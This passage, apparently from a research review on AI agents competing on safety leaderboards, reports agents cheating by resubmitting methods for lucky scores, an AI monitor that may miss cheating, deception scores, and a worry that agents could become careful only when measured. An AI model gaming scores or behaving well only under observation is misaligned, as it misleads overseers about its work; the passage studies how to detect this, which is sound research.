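A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and one of the lucky resubmissions reached the top three. This is a much lower rate than in Vaid's experiments, where a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. But honest work could succeed here, unlike in those experiments. The monitor may also have missed some cheating, since it was an AI model too.

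The safeguards were weakest against small losses. The check on general abilities reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the consistent direction suggests that the methods traded some of this ability, which the score didn't reward, for safety.

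Chen and colleagues also tested whether behavior kept improving as scores rose. For two failures, they took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard and had another AI model try to provoke the failure in conversation. On a scale where 10 is worst, deception fell from 8.1 at the bottom to 5.4 in the middle, but was 5.7 for the winning method. Susceptibility to hidden instructions fell from 7.8 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already showed most of the improvement. With so few methods tested, it isn't clear whether improvement stopped there or only slowed.

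This design changes what counts as output, so that careless work earns less. It can't help where nobody has a good measure of the work's quality. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), argues that many important tasks in AI safety research lack one. Both humans and agents could miss errors in these tasks, leaving people confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

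### Following rigor over successive rounds

None of these projects measured whether agents' false positive rate rises or falls as a community goes through more rounds. An experimenter could find out by mixing hypotheses with known answers into the agents' tasks, some about artificial data with no effect and others about data with a planted effect. If the agents can't tell these from ordinary tasks, the share of false hypotheses they confirm in each round directly measures rigor.

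Detecting a change from 0.05 to 0.20, the difference between the careful and careless labs of 2016, would take about 75 false hypotheses at each of the two times. Detecting a change from 0.05 to 0.10 would take about 435. Both figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, which selection makes unlikely. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the whole community several times, with and without the feature under test, as Jin and colleagues did with their simulated worlds.

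| Design | What to compare | Evidence that the design protects rigor |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for careful review | Communities that get the reward for a limited time and communities that never do | The false positive rate stays lower after the reward ends |
| Grants before results | Grants based on proposals and grants based on earlier positive results, with the same total computing time | The false positive rate rises only when grants follow positive results |
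| Payment for reproductions | Payment for success, for any completed check, and for the correct verdict on planted findings | Checkers become more accurate, and original findings become more reliable |
| A protected score | Building on the highest-scoring methods and building on randomly chosen ones | Scores on new hidden tests keep rising along with the visible score |

In the second comparison, the experimenter should also vary whether judges can see a lab's reputation, because visible reputations could bring back the reward for positive results. All four tests would need fresh hypotheses in every round, because if agents learned to recognize the planted ones, selection would favor agents that were careful only when someone was measuring.
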